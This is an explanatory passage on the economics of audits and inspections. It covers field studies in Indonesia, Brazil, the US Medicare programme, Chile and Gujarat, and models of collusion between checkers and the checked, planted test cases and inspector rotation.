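To measure theft independently, Olken sent engineers to every village once the road was finished. They estimated what each road should have cost by digging ten holes in it to gauge the quantity of materials, and by asking suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken counted the difference between this estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. Some sand and gravel is always lost during construction, so the researchers also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

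In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages. Olken's overall estimate is a fall of about eight percentage points, but the size varies with the statistical method, and one estimate for the roads alone is only 4.8 points, which could be chance. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall, since villages that had an audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one.

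The chance of an audit had risen 25-fold, but missing spending fell by less than a third. In the deterrence condition, q and F may explain why. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked receipts. Such faults are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors do not seem to have been wholly corrupt, because less money was missing where they gave the accounts better marks. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and Olken's estimates imply that audits cut missing spending to about 6% in their villages.

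Theft may also have changed form. The auditors did not check who worked on the road. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work. Olken leans towards the view that nepotism replaced theft, though relatives may simply have been more reliable workers.

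Each audit cost $335, plus $31 of villagers' time, and reduced theft by about $468. After allowing for the longer life of a better-built road, Olken estimated the net benefit at about $250 per village. An audit rate of 25% or 50% might have been better value, because costs rise in proportion to the number of audits, while each increase in the rate probably changes behaviour less than the last.

### Asking the villagers to watch

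Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head, who normally sends the invitations, can fill the room with supporters. In a third of the villages, chosen at random, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each accountability meeting. In another third, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, which villagers could drop in a sealed box, and read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

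The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the meetings were more likely to discuss corruption. Serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, remained rare. The two schemes reduced missing spending by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The average combines a cut of 14 to 22 points in missing wages with no effect of the invitations on missing materials, and materials were a much larger part of the budget. A common trick was to persuade people to work for nothing and then bill the project for their wages. A worker who exposed this could expect to be paid, whereas the benefit of exposing a theft of gravel would be spread over the whole village. Olken found some support for this explanation, because the effect on wages was weaker where more workers came from outside the village and so could not attend the meetings.

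Comment forms reduced missing spending by five to nine points when schools sent them home with pupils, but not when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The comments collected through the heads were more favourable, presumably because the heads had given the forms to people who would approve of the project.

### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Indonesian villages knew they would be audited, but mayors in Brazil did not know whether their municipality would be. From 2003 the federal audit office chose municipalities by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery, and audited their use of federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each, and their report was published online and sent to prosecutors, the police and the courts.

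Some municipalities were audited more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare places with and without an earlier audit. Corruption was 8% lower in places that had been audited before. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by 20%. Audits had no detectable effect on mere mismanagement, such as badly completed documents.

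Audits can reduce corruption by removing corrupt mayors or by deterring those who remain. To isolate the second effect, Avis and colleagues looked at mayors who were audited twice in the same term, with no election in between. The later audits found 12.7% less corruption than audits of places without an earlier one. The effect was no weaker for second-term mayors, who had little to fear from voters because they could not stand again. In their statistical model, fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. That share is less certain than the 8% average reduction, because the separate comparisons are imprecise and allow for a sizeable effect through voters.

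Past audits affected mayors who stayed in office. This is puzzling because the deterrence condition contains only the chance of a future audit, which the lottery made equal for municipalities in the same state. Avis and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that mayors did not know this chance, p. The number of lotteries varied with the federal budget, from one to seven a year. Over a four-year term, the chance of an audit ranged from about 9% in Minas Gerais to 26% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors seem to have estimated their chance from what they saw around them. Each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% where there was a local AM radio station, but had no effect where there were no local media.

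When the researchers simulated giving every mayor full information about neighbouring audits, the effect was small. Some mayors would learn that audits were more common than they had thought, and others that they were rarer. The simulation therefore gives only weak support for publicising audits as widely as possible.

A specific warning of an audit can have a larger effect. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the audit office told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The warning raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

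Mayors may have learned to hide corruption rather than give it up. The researchers found no sign that mayors with an earlier audit had switched between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated bills, or moved spending into areas where corruption was rarer. Mayors could not predict which programmes the auditors would examine, so they had no obvious place to hide it. These tests cannot rule out concealment that the auditors missed.

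### Medicare's auditors

The largest measured return comes from audits of hospitals in the United States. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, whatever their length. This makes short stays profitable, and officials suspected that hospitals were admitting patients who did not need to stay. In 2011 Medicare told four private firms, each covering one region, to look for unnecessary stays and reclaim the money. At the peak, they audited 4% of all admissions.

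Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found that each dollar Medicare spent on its hospital audits saved it $24 to $29. Some audit firms audited far more than others, so Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of the borders between the firms' regions. Raising a hospital's audit rate by one percentage point reduced its Medicare admissions by about 2%. By the main estimate, 89% of the savings came from stays that no longer took place and 11% from reclaimed payments. Medicare had counted only the reclaimed payments when it judged whether the programme was worthwhile.

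Hospitals paid no fine on top of the reclaimed payment, but audits could still deter them. F was larger than g because a hospital had already spent money on treating the patient. If Medicare pays $10,000 for a stay that costs the hospital $8,000, the hospital gains $2,000 if no auditor objects and must return the whole $10,000 if one does. Deterrence then requires a p·q of only 20%, the hospital's profit margin on the stay. Audits of this kind therefore work best on stays that are barely profitable.

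Fear of repayment was probably only one reason admissions fell. Many of the unnecessary admissions seem to have been mistakes that hospitals had no reason to correct while Medicare paid for them. Under heavier auditing, more hospitals installed software that shows doctors whether an admission meets the insurer's rules. Admissions fell gradually over two years and stayed down in 2014 and 2015, when there were far fewer audits.

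The return of $24 to $29 per dollar leaves out the hospitals' costs. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly in a single burst in 2011. By Shi's figures, each extra percentage point on the audit rate saved Medicare $2.08 million, but cost Medicare $88,000 in fees and hospitals $455,000 in compliance. With both costs counted, the return falls to a little under $4 per dollar.

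Harm to patients is harder to establish. From 2013, auditors could not question the need for a stay that spanned two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a greater risk of an audit. Shi found that Florida hospitals became less likely to admit the later arrivals, by up to 25% for patients of medium severity. These patients were no more likely to return to hospital within 30 days. This is reassuring about borderline admissions, but the data did not record deaths, and most of the affected patients still received care in hospital, under observation rather than as inpatients.

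Hospitals complained about the audits, and by 2015 Medicare had paused the programme to examine their objections. It also offered to return 68% of the disputed payments to hospitals that dropped their appeals.

### Random and targeted samples

Medicare's audit firms earned a fee of 9% to 12.5% of the payments they corrected, so they used software to pick out the claims most likely to contain an error. In 2011 they found an overpayment in 37% of the claims they reviewed by hand. Because the firms selected claims this way, that figure is a poor guide to the error rate across all Medicare claims. Medicare measures the overall rate through a separate programme that draws claims at random.

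Suppose a ministry has 10,000 claims and can afford 500 audits. A risk score flags 1,000 claims, of which 40% contain errors. Of the other 9,000, 5% contain errors. In total, 850 claims (8.5%) contain errors, although the ministry does not know this.

| How the ministry uses its 500 audits | Errors found | Estimate of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random from the 10,000 claims | about 43 | 8.5%, give or take 2.4 points |
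| All from the high-risk group | about 200 | None |
| 400 at random from the high-risk group, 100 at random from the rest | about 165 | 8.5%, give or take 3.9 points |

Targeting finds almost five times as many errors as a random sample. But it misses the 450 errors in the other group, more than half of the total. It also sets p, the chance of an audit, to zero for 9,000 claims, and agents who work out how the risk score works can safely cheat on those.

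The mixed design keeps most of the benefit of targeting. The ministry can still estimate the overall rate, though with a wider margin of error. Every claim has a known chance of selection, so the ministry can weight the results from each group by its size, which gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. A ministry that wants a precise figure, or doubts its risk score, should put more of its audits into the random part.

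An official whose office is chosen for audit by public lottery cannot easily claim to be the victim of a political grudge. Random audits also show whether agents are making fewer errors. Targeted audits show this less clearly, because if they find fewer errors than last year, agents may have become more honest or the risk score may have stopped working.

Targeted audits work better than random ones where serious violations are rare and local staff know where to look, as the pollution inspectors in Gujarat did. No sample, random or not, can reveal errors that auditors fail to recognise. If 10% of claims are false and auditors detect 80% of those (q = 0.8), auditing a random sample will give an estimated rate of about 8%. Back-checking some of the audits can help show how much they miss.

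### Predictable visits

An average audit rate can hide large differences from day to day. Suppose an inspector visits a market one day in five, and g, q and F are as in the contractor example, so that honesty requires an audit rate of at least 12.5%. If every visit falls on a Monday, the rate is 100% on Mondays and zero on the other four days, when traders can cheat. If the inspector draws lots each morning, the rate is 20% every day, which is enough to keep traders honest all week. The inspector has to make a new draw each day, because if he chooses one random day a week, traders can cheat safely for the rest of the week once the visit is over. Brazil's lottery had a similar weakness, because a municipality could not be drawn again until 3 to 12 further lotteries had passed.

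*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested the predictability of inspections in Chilean fish markets. Chile bans catching and selling hake, an endangered fish, every September, when the fish reproduces. The researchers randomly varied how inspectors visited vendors. They also sent mystery shoppers, who posed as customers, to find out each day who was still selling hake.

Predictable visits were less effective than unpredictable ones and, more surprisingly, frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones. In an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) explain that frequent visits were meant to stop vendors from shifting their illegal sales to other days and markets. But vendors learned from each visit how inspectors worked, and those visited more often found ways round the fines sooner.

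In the deterrence condition, p (the chance of an inspection) rose, but q (the chance that an inspection detects cheating) fell. If doubling the visits raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 while vendors' new tricks cut q from 0.8 to 0.3, then p·q drops from 0.16 to 0.12, and the extra inspections make cheating safer. This may not last, since inspectors can learn too. The Cato Institute's research summary, *Slippery Fish*, presents the case for fewer visits as short-term.

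Chile also tried a campaign to inform consumers about the ban. It aimed to reduce demand, and so g, the profit from an illegal sale, rather than raise the risk of a fine. The campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme at almost the same value for money. It was also easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

### Committing to be unpredictable

Even if unpredictable inspections deter better, a principal who promises random inspections may not carry them out. Once the threat has made every agent comply, each inspection costs money and finds no violations, so a principal with a tight budget is tempted to skip some. Under a random scheme nobody can tell whether it has done so, because a month without a visit may just be luck. Agents who suspect that the principal is skipping inspections will begin to cheat.

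*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) analyses how predictable inspections should be when rules take continuous effort to follow, as safety standards do. A principal who can commit to random inspections spends less on them than one who uses a fixed timetable. A principal who cannot commit does best with regular visits on known dates. The agent would notice a missed visit and stop making an effort, which gives the principal a reason to keep inspecting.

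Inspections on known dates can still deter violations in this model because compliance changes slowly. A factory that has neglected its equipment for months cannot be sure of fixing it before the inspection, whereas a vendor can hide a box of hake in a minute. Predictable inspections therefore suit problems that take a long time to fix. In the model, agents also report their own lapses in return for a lower penalty. Without the lower penalty, an agent would keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection.

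*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) reaches a similar result for a regulator who sets pollution limits without knowing what it costs each firm to cut emissions. A firm with low costs may claim high ones to get a looser limit. The regulator can discourage this by inspecting some firms at random and rewarding those that told the truth with a limit even looser than they need. But once an inspection reveals a firm's costs, the regulator would rather impose a strict limit. Random inspection therefore helps only if the regulator can commit in advance to both the inspections and the limits. Otherwise, the regulator does best to always inspect after some cost reports and never after others.

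To make random inspection credible, Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or opening the records to the public. Brazil's public draw let anyone see which municipalities were due for an audit. But it did not commit the government to holding a set number of lotteries, and the government held fewer when money was short.

### When audits drive agents to worse procedures

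Auditors can examine some procedures more easily than others, and agents may respond by choosing the ones that leave less to examine. Chilean public bodies can buy goods by auction or directly from a supplier they choose. Auctions have more rules and paperwork. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied what public bodies did after an audit, using a regression discontinuity. This method compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it, which should be alike in other respects.

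Audits led to fewer auctions and less competition between suppliers. Small firms, local firms and existing suppliers became more likely to win contracts. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* points out that this change ran against the aims of the procurement rules the auditors were enforcing.

The auditors' own checklists were the cause. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct purchases, and found twice as many infractions. The extra checks could have produced the extra infractions even if officials ran auctions just as well. If an official makes a mistake in 5% of steps, a purchase with 10 checkable steps has a 40% chance of at least one mistake, and a purchase with 20 has a 64% chance. An official who wants a clean report will choose the procedure with fewer checks, even if it costs the public more. Similarly, Punjab's procurement officers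 worried more about incomplete paperwork than about overpaying.

Auditors could reduce this distortion by reporting infractions as a share of the checks they made, so that a longer procedure did not automatically look worse. They could also ask why an official had chosen a procedure other than an auction. Neither change would help much if auditors still looked only at paperwork. In the Indonesian villages, the engineers who dug up the road could measure how much gravel was missing, while the official auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as badly kept ledgers.

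## Who appoints, pays and re-checks the checker

An auditor who measures the right thing must also be willing to report what they find. In many inspection systems, the firm under inspection chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason to find nothing wrong. Company accounts, credit ratings and carbon offsets usually work this way. Boeing pays the employees who inspect its aircraft for the FAA, and installers paid coordinators in the British insulation scheme described later. Auditors may lose a client if they report a violation, and may attract others if they are known to be lenient.

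Regulators accept this conflict of interest partly because they have too few inspectors of their own. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. The government also saves money when firms pay for their own audits.

### Private pollution audits in Gujarat

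The state of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits in 1996, on the orders of its High Court. Farmers had sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In this system the board is the principal, the auditor is the checker and the plant is the client.

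*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable, and that the board gave them only a cursory review. This was the case even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

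Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
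| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees for every audit |
| Who re-checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, with a 20% chance of an unannounced back-check |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually about ten days later. They were certified for a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. The auditors knew that back-checks would happen but could not tell which of their readings the colleges would repeat.

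The back-checks also determined the auditors' pay in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading)/s

where s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged d over six water pollutants and three air pollutants separately, and then took the average of the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor agreed with the back-checks overall. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Readings that are too high can cancel out others that are too low, so the score picks up consistent bias better than carelessness.

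### How much the auditors had been hiding

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system for back-checks that the auditors did not expect. The colleges found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors had falsely reported compliance in 29% of their readings.

The pattern was clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from factory boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They reported 73% of plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. They also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found. An auditor only covering up for polluters would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors were probably writing down a number just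 inside the limit without measuring anything.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points, but did not end them. For particulate matter, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from attracting more honest auditors. Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation for the false reports, since these firms could measure pollution properly when they had reason to.

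### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but many were still over the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the penalties the board imposed after its own inspections. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. It did so in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the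 limit.

The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reporting. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings almost halves the estimated reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine because those plants had broken the limits before and their other samples were also far above average. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

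### Four changes tested as one package

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new system got all of them, with pay for accuracy added in the second year. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues make a plausible but untested argument that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, which would weaken the effect of back-checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, even an auditor whom the board assigned at random would have to cut corners.

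The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. Pollution readings at plants under the new system fell steadily during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Readings at the other plants did not jump. However, the researchers had also shown auditors how they scored on their first-year readings, and this feedback may have had an effect too. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after an unexpected back-check at one of them. This suggests that back-checks do some good even where the client chooses the auditor.

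Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by an organisation that supported the experiment, says that the board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checking in 2012. High Court approval took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that auditors would also have their work double-checked. Yet in 2019 nobody was repeating the measurements on site. Officials were scrutinising the written reports instead, which gave them little chance of spotting a plausible number that the auditor had made up.

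The 80% reduction is therefore weak evidence about the system Gujarat actually runs. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the changes depend on one another, an assigned auditor who faces no back-checks can still agree privately with the plant on what to report.

### India's national rules

In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a national register of private auditors. The rules provide for random selection of auditors, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis by two law students. But industries can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, Mongabay India reports, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The rules forbid an auditor to have financial or other ties to the industries it audits, but if the plant still pays for the audit, the main tie remains.

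When an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails under the rules, as long as the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. The two students object that this makes the private audit merely advisory, and that regulators may repeat every inspection because they are unsure how much weight the audit carries. They suggest, among other alternatives, that officials review a random subset of audits within a fixed time. If that review included fresh measurements, it would amount to the back-checks that Gujarat left out.

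The ministry has appointed the National Productivity Council to certify auditors and monitor their performance. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* describes the council as an autonomous body under the government department that promotes industry, with the commerce minister as its president. Before the appointment, Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, warned that the scheme would depend on how strict and independent the body given this job was. The council can suspend or cancel auditors' certificates, but it will need an independent source of information, such as back-checks, to know which ones.

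### The price of silence

An auditor who no longer depends on a plant for work can still take bribes from it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) set out the standard model of this problem, which has three tiers: a principal, a supervisor who collects information and a worker whom the supervisor watches. Earlier models had only two tiers, so they could not represent collusion between the supervisor and the worker.

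In Tirole's main example, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the firm can observe every payment between the two, it can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. The firm can use the reports to dock the worker's pay for faulty pieces. But if the two can make secret payments, the worker would rather give the engineer part of the money at stake than lose all of it, and the engineer would rather take a share than report the truth for no extra pay. In the extreme case, where the firm can observe only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the firm would do better without an engineer.

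The version that Tirole published in 1986 is the usual source for the condition that prevents such a deal. Let S be what a truthful report would cost the client, and so the most the client would pay for silence. Secret payments are inefficient, because cash can leave a trail and a favour may be worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the giver. If a fraction c of the payment is lost in this way, the checker receives at most (1 − c)S. To make honesty pay, the principal must offer a reward r for reporting the violation such that

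r ≥ (1 − c)S

Suppose an honest report would force a plant to spend £10,000 on cleaning up, and 30% of any bribe is lost in concealing it. The auditor could then get up to £7,000 for staying silent, so the reward for reporting must be at least £7,000.

Back-checks make honesty cheaper, because they add the expected penalty from the deterrence condition to the auditor's side of the scale:

r ≥ (1 − c)S − p·q·F

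If an auditor who lies faces a 20% chance of a back-check, and the back-check would certainly expose the lie and cost the auditor £15,000 in future work, the expected penalty is £3,000. The necessary reward then falls to £4,000, and a plant would have to offer a larger bribe to keep the auditor silent.

The principal cannot solve the problem just by making the reward very large. If the reward, r, is greater than the plant's loss, S, an auditor could invent a violation, compensate the plant and still come out ahead. An auditor who can fabricate evidence could also demand money for not using it. Gujarat's experiment avoided this danger by rewarding auditors whose reports agreed with the back-checks, so they gained nothing by exaggerating.

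The formula also helps explain why Tirole's engineer is worthless when secret payments cost nothing. With c = 0, the reward has to be at least S, so the firm pays the engineer at least as much for each reported fault as it takes from the worker. Together, the engineer and the worker lose nothing when the worker makes faulty pieces, so the penalty no longer deters. Anything that makes secret payments more difficult or wasteful therefore helps the principal. This is one argument for banning gifts and for barring inspectors from joining a firm soon after inspecting it.

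Many of the favours in real organisations do not involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's research on a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where managers found it very hard to learn from foremen what was happening in the workshops. The foremen usually sided with their workers. Foremen gain something by protecting people they have to work with every day, and an auditor would never find that gain in bank records.

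### Paying the checker not to look

A bribe can also come before the inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between paying a supervisor to misreport the findings of an inspection and paying the supervisor to stop monitoring. The second kind can be more attractive because the supervisor also saves the effort of checking. Gujarat's old system looked much like this second kind, since the usual fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

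Suppose that checking costs the auditor e, and that it reveals a violation with probability v. An honest auditor expects to earn v·r − e. A plant that does not know in advance what the audit would find will pay up to v·S to avoid it, of which the auditor receives (1 − c)v·S. Honesty then requires

r ≥ (1 − c)S + e/v

With the same figures as before and a checking cost of £200, the reward has to rise by £400, to £7,400, if half of all checks reveal a violation. If only one check in 20 reveals one, the reward has to rise by £4,000. Bac and Kucuksenel similarly found that a principal can ignore this type of collusion when checking is cheap and likely to produce information. The collusion is a greater danger where checking is laborious and violations are rare, as in the inspection of well-run factories.

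### Planting cases with known answers

When violations are rare, an inspector who stays at home and reports that all is well will nearly always be right. The principal cannot tell this inspector from one who checked carefully and found nothing. Back-checks do not help much, because most of them will confirm the lazy inspector's report.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to check, even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The principal occasionally asks someone in secret to break the rules, and pays the monitor for reporting it. The monitor does not know which cases are tests and so has to check all of them. Rahman calls the result virtual enforcement, because people follow the rules except on the rare occasions when the principal has asked them not to.

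If the principal plants violations in a fraction m of cases, a careful check finds them with probability q, and the monitor earns R for each one, checking is worth the effort e when

m·q·R ≥ e

Suppose that a proper check takes effort that an inspector values at £50, planted violations make up 5% of cases, and a careful inspector finds 90% of them. The reward for each one found must then be at least £1,111 to cover the effort of checking. The principal also has to penalise false alarms, or an inspector could collect every reward by reporting a violation in every case. To identify false alarms, the principal needs some cases that it knows to be clean.

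Planted cases also measure a checker's detection rate, which an ordinary audit cannot do. An inspector who finds 12 of 20 planted violations has an estimated detection rate of 60%, give or take about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted cases, the margin narrows to about 10 points.

The method suits some programmes much better than others. A ministry can easily slip a prepared file with a deliberate error into an official's caseload, but it can hardly ask a factory to pollute a river. Participants can also undermine the test, for example if a plant manager who has agreed to break a limit for the principal warns the auditor and shares the reward. The test cases must look real, since an inspector who can recognise them will take care over those and neglect the rest.

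Duflo and colleagues considered back-checks a good substitute for planted cases in Gujarat because pollution varied enough by itself. An auditor who reported the same safe number each time would soon disagree with the colleges' readings. But conditions may change between the two visits, so even an honest auditor will sometimes seem wrong. A planted case avoids this problem because it has only one right answer.

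### Rotating inspectors

Tirole argued that long relationships make collusion easier, because people who expect to deal with each other for years can return favours later. Organisations may therefore prefer short relationships, and Tirole offered this as an explanation for consulting firms and for civil servants who move from post to post.

Florida restaurant inspections provide some evidence on the effect of changing inspectors. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had reported on a second visit, after controlling for how strict each inspector was. An earlier version of the study (Jin and Lee, 2014), which covered inspections from 2003 to 2010, found a larger gap where the previous inspector had been to the restaurant more often.

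Jin and Lee think inspectors probably find more violations on a first visit because they pay closer attention. If so, rotation can help even where nobody is taking favours, because inspectors stop noticing things in a kitchen they have seen several times. However, nobody re-checked these inspections, so some of the extra violations may have been trivial or wrong.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when the audit team had less experience or training. This was not an experiment, so teams may have differed in the kinds of factory they visited. But the result on payment agrees with Gujarat's, and the result on repeat visits agrees with Florida's.

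Rotating checkers means losing local knowledge. The board's own inspectors in Gujarat knew which plants were likely to be the worst polluters, and a newcomer would have to learn this. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where the work is complex, as when a financial auditor has to learn a company's books.

How often an agency should rotate inspectors depends largely on how long a new inspector takes to learn a site. Suppose an inspection takes one day, a new inspector finds 15% more violations than a returning one, and the agency can pay for 300 days of work a year. If a chemical plant takes two extra days to learn, the agency can carry out 100 inspections a year when it changes inspectors annually and 200 when it changes them every four years, so inspectors would find far fewer violations under annual rotation. If a restaurant takes only a tenth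 of a day to learn, annual rotation reduces the number of inspections from 293 to 273, but inspectors find about 3% more violations in total.

Rotating inspectors achieves little if clients still choose the next one. Gujarat's old rules forced plants to change audit firms after three years, but the next firm also wanted to keep its clients. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, supported compulsory rotation of company auditors when Congress tightened the law in 2002, but the final act did not include it.

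### Requiring two signatures

Many organisations require two people to approve a decision, on the theory that a client would have to bribe both of them. If half of all officials would take a bribe and they decide independently, requiring two signatures cuts the share of cases in which a bribe succeeds from 50% to 25%, and the client has to pay two bribes instead of one.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch tested the idea in a bribery experiment, *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?*, and found that two deciders were no safer than one. The calculation above fails if the two officials influence each other. One may persuade the other, or each may feel less guilty about a shared decision. The experiment undermines the assumption that a second signature must help, but it does not prove that second signatures are useless in government, because a bribery game cannot reproduce the risk of losing a career.

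Honest officials can also weaken each other's work. If one careful checker finds 80% of errors, two who work independently should find 96%. But if each relies on the other and finds only 50%, the pair will find 75%, which is worse than one careful checker. PIP's assessors and case managers may be relying on each other in this way.

A back-check is stronger than a second signature because the second person takes a new measurement instead of approving the first person's report. Gujarat's colleges also had the advantage of not working alongside the auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that their experiment ran for only two years, and that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. A principal could reduce this risk by changing the back-checkers from time to time, or by planting cases for them as well.

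### Competition among certifiers

Governments have often hired or licensed private inspectors after their own had failed. In the Netherlands, an explosion at a fireworks factory in Enschede killed 22 people in 2000, and a fire in a Volendam pub killed 14 on New Year's Eve that year. Inquiries after these and other accidents found that municipal building inspectors could not enforce the rules well enough to keep buildings safe (van der Heijden, 2009, *Building regulatory enforcement regimes*). The government responded in part by letting certified private firms do some of the work.

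Private inspectors have more authority in some places than in others. In the Netherlands at the time, they could assess only a building's design. In some parts of Australia, they could also issue the permit and inspect the construction. Mistakes in inspecting construction are hard to correct because walls and floors soon hide the work. Earlier research that van der Heijden reviews found that private enforcement can achieve the same compliance at a lower cost, or more compliance at the same cost, but can also reduce fairness, credibility and accountability.

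Competition between certifiers can encourage leniency, because the customer often wants a pass even though the public needs an accurate test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 garages and other facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, which gave them a motive to be lenient.

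Suppose a customer's future tests and repairs are worth £300 to a garage. If it is the only garage nearby and 10% of customers leave after a failed test, failing a car costs the garage £30 on average. If there are several rivals and half the customers leave, the average cost is £150. The government then needs an expected penalty five times as large to deter the garage from passing cars that should fail.

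A good reputation could in principle encourage accurate reports, if clients valued a certificate that others trusted. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also note that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few large firms, where each has a valuable name to protect. But they add that a concentrated market does not keep reports reliable without oversight, citing the United States, where three agencies dominated the rating of bonds before the financial crisis of 2008.

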